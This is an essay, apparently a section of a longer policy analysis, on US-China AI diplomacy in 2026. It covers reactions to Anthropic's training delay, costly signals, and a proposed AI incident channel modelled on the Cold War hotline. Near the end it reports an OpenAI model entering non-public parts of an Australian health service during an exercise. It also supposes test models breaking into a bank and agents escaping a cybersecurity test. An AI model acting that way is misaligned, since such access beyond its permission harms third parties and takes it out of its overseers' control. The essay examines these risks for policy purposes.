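The first Chinese reactions came mainly from business and technology outlets. In *刚刚，Claude 宣布推迟新模型训练，ChatGPT 也开始劝大家别卷了* (2026), the technology site 爱范儿 called the delay a considerable sacrifice for a company competing with OpenAI and Google. It also reported that OpenAI's leaders had published an essay the same day calling for shared safety standards and a limit on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. 凤凰网科技 agreed that six weeks mattered, but noted that smaller experiments were continuing and quoted an American critic who thought that neither 14 days nor 90 would contain the risk. 樊 (2026), in *Anthropic将下一代AI模型预训练推迟至明年1月*, discussed the decision in the context of the Democrats regaining control of Congress.

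This coverage was much friendlier than the response to the September essay. It mostly treated the delay as a story about American business and politics, which is reasonable because Amodei was mainly addressing American lawmakers and competitors. He described a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practice attracts talented staff and so pushes other companies to copy it. For example, he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic.

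The essay weakens its own value as a signal to China. Amodei writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", and he still wants export controls. One of the delay's main purposes is to make the model's weights harder to steal, and Chinese intelligence is an obvious potential thief. A Chinese official could accept that the delay was sincere and expensive and still conclude that Anthropic was using the time to lock China out.

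The larger difficulty is that Anthropic does not control what the United States does. Its American competitors can keep training while it waits, and the US government showed in June that it could decide overnight who could use the company's models. On 19 November President Trump told Pacific leaders that he would oppose "globalist" efforts to regulate or stifle AI (Castillo and Kurtenbach, 2026, *APEC serves as a backdrop for big power politics*). A planner in Beijing trying to predict what the United States will do with its most powerful systems has to give Trump's statement more weight than Amodei's.

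The same caution applies to Chinese companies. If DeepSeek announced a delay, Americans who believe the Communist Party can direct any Chinese company would ask whether the party had ordered it and whether the army had stopped too. They might find it easier to interpret a Chinese company's restraint as state policy, but they would be less likely to hear from a whistleblower if the restraint was fake.

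Lifland wants the signal to come from the whole country. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China", and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, the United States would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. A national pause would certainly be a big enough sacrifice for China to notice, but it is probably too big for a government that doubts China will respond. The plan to resume makes the pause safer but less convincing, because the United States gives up less if it can end the pause at any time.

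A government can make other sacrifices to reassure a rival. Easing chip controls would be a strong signal because nobody can take back chips that a rival has installed. The permission to sell Nvidia's H200 in China was a weaker signal than it might have been, because Washington asked for a share of the revenue, which made the sale look like business. China could disclose a serious accident in one of its laboratories or let foreign experts examine its best models.

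### From Geneva to Washington

President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to begin official talks on AI, and American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra, who later moved to Anthropic, co-led the American team. Afterwards, each government told its own public mainly what it had complained about. The American side said it had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese side said it had taken a stern position on American restrictions. No second round followed before Biden left office.

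In November 2024, at a meeting in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a weak signal. Neither country was known to be planning otherwise, and a government that had secretly automated its launch system could have made the same statement just as easily, because nobody inspects such systems. Still, the United States had been asking China to make this commitment for some time, and China agreed even though it had suspended arms-control talks in July over American weapons sales to Taiwan. Its agreement suggests that the two governments can separate a narrow danger from their wider quarrel.

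Presidents Trump and Xi took up the subject again in Beijing in May 2026, and Xi made a state visit to Washington in September. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and speed up work on military crisis communications. Analysts saw no major breakthrough but valued the working groups as a way to keep disputes from growing.

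The two governments described what they had agreed on in noticeably different terms.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| **Name** | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| **Purpose** | Managing shared risks and preventing misunderstandings | Exchanging views on risks and benefits |
| **Incident channel** | Either side can promptly warn the other of a serious incident | A channel for communication about AI-related incidents |
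| **Subjects for November** | Checks on advanced systems before release, and human authority over important decisions | None listed in the official summary |

The White House said that both leaders had chosen the term "super intelligence", according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). But *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin on the agreement from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, uses only "artificial intelligence". The difference may just be stylistic, since Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence". The word "benefits" in the Chinese account probably matters more, because it would let Chinese negotiators bring up access to chips and models, which the American account of the dialogue leaves out.

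Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fuller American description of the dialogue in a November speech. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, presented the dialogue as newly launched, although the leaders had agreed on it and the channel in September.

Soon after the September summit, 玉渊谭天, an account run by China's state broadcaster, published its own list of what to settle next. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* proposed that the two countries first define a serious risk, then set rules on which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what should happen to a side that failed to report. It also called for China to take a full part in discussions of AI, and for more countries to have a say. The first two requests are practical, and an American official could easily have written them. The last matches Beijing's older complaint about who writes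 the rules.

### Did the November dialogue take place?

There seems to be no public record that the dialogue due in November 2026 was held. On 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the first meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the department in charge (reported in 华尔街见闻's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行*). On 17 November EconoTimes reported that neither government had announced a date. A week later *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on the Chinese business site 财新网, still described the dialogue as due that month.

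The officials may have met without announcing it. China's commerce ministry took six days to disclose that a new Board of Trade had met by video on 13 November. Or the dialogue may have slipped to December, when Trump and Xi expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

Beijing can already say that AI talks have begun. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the commerce ministry as saying that a first AI dialogue took place during trade negotiations in September, and Xinhua accordingly called the November session the "next round". Holding AI talks inside trade negotiations is practical because the officials already meet regularly. But the current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt talks about AI accidents.

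Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The meeting does not appear to have produced a new agreement on AI. It took place amid new American restrictions on AI chips. Analysts interviewed for CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) counted these restrictions among the main threats to the improvement in relations.

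The two leaders did show warmth at the summit. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, notes that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. Trump said that while both were in charge, "we are never going to have a problem". Meeting a guest at the airport requires little sacrifice, so an ambitious leader would do it as readily as a peaceful one. Trump's remark also gives no assurance about his successors, and a planner deciding whether to build data centres or chip factories has to consider the next president too.

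Xi's call for coordination was also a weak signal, since it came from the country that is behind. China would gain, too, from the open trade in technology that he asked for in the same city. George Chen, a consultant Ng interviewed, thought the two governments might do better to start with farm trade, where results come more easily and could build some trust for harder subjects.

### What a warning channel can do

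Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. Four years later, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, by mistake. President Johnson sent aircraft towards it and used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier that their only task was to find out what had happened. Soviet officers who saw American warplanes heading for the war zone then didn't have to guess why. Johnson could explain the flights without saying what America wanted in the Middle East.

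An AI incident channel could do the same if a model under test broke into a Chinese bank's computers. The American government could report the break-in within hours and pass on the technical details needed to stop it. Neither government would need to trust the other's long-term aims, because both would rather avoid a fight over a mistake.

EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel agreed on in September, which incidents would qualify or what either side should do after a warning. It cites Christopher LaRoche, who argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could still mistake a technical failure for an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union eventually worked out such details during the Cold War. In 1971 they promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear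 weapon, and in 1987 they agreed to open permanently staffed centres for exchanging messages.

Choosing a reporting threshold for AI will be harder. If the two governments had to report every loss of control inside a laboratory, each would give the other a running list of its developers' weaknesses. Reporting only incidents that reached the other country's computers could be too late, because the victim might already have noticed and drawn the wrong conclusion. A sensible first version would probably cover any system that has escaped its developer's control and could reach foreign networks, whether or not it has done so.

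Governments also depend on companies to tell them what their models do. In June 2026, during an internal exercise, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. If the service had been Chinese, the US government could not have warned China until OpenAI had noticed and reported what its model was doing.

Sceptics have good historical grounds to doubt that a rival will answer a call in a crisis. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers, and Beijing declined. A government that is angry or has not yet decided what to say may prefer silence. Sceptics can also point out that while the governments were discussing a channel, Washington was adding new chip restrictions, which affect China's AI industry every day and not just in an emergency.

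The channel also cannot show what a research programme is for. If one side warns that a group of AI agents has escaped from a cybersecurity test, the other learns that the developer lost control of them, but not whether it was training them to repair networks or to break into them. The warning may even increase the other side's fear by revealing for the first time what the agents can do. To find out what the training was for, a government would need inspections or some other verification, and the two countries have not agreed to any.

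Supporters of talks mostly do not claim otherwise. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, suggested that cooperation might begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, and warned that distrust could slow even those. On this view, a channel is worth having because it requires little from either side and because accidents will happen whatever each side believes about the other.

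Reporting accidents could also serve as a costly signal. A government that reports an embarrassing accident before its rival finds out loses some prestige and reveals a weakness, which a government that cared only about looking strong would be reluctant to do. Reports of serious accidents would be the most convincing, since a cunning government could admit a few minor ones without losing much.
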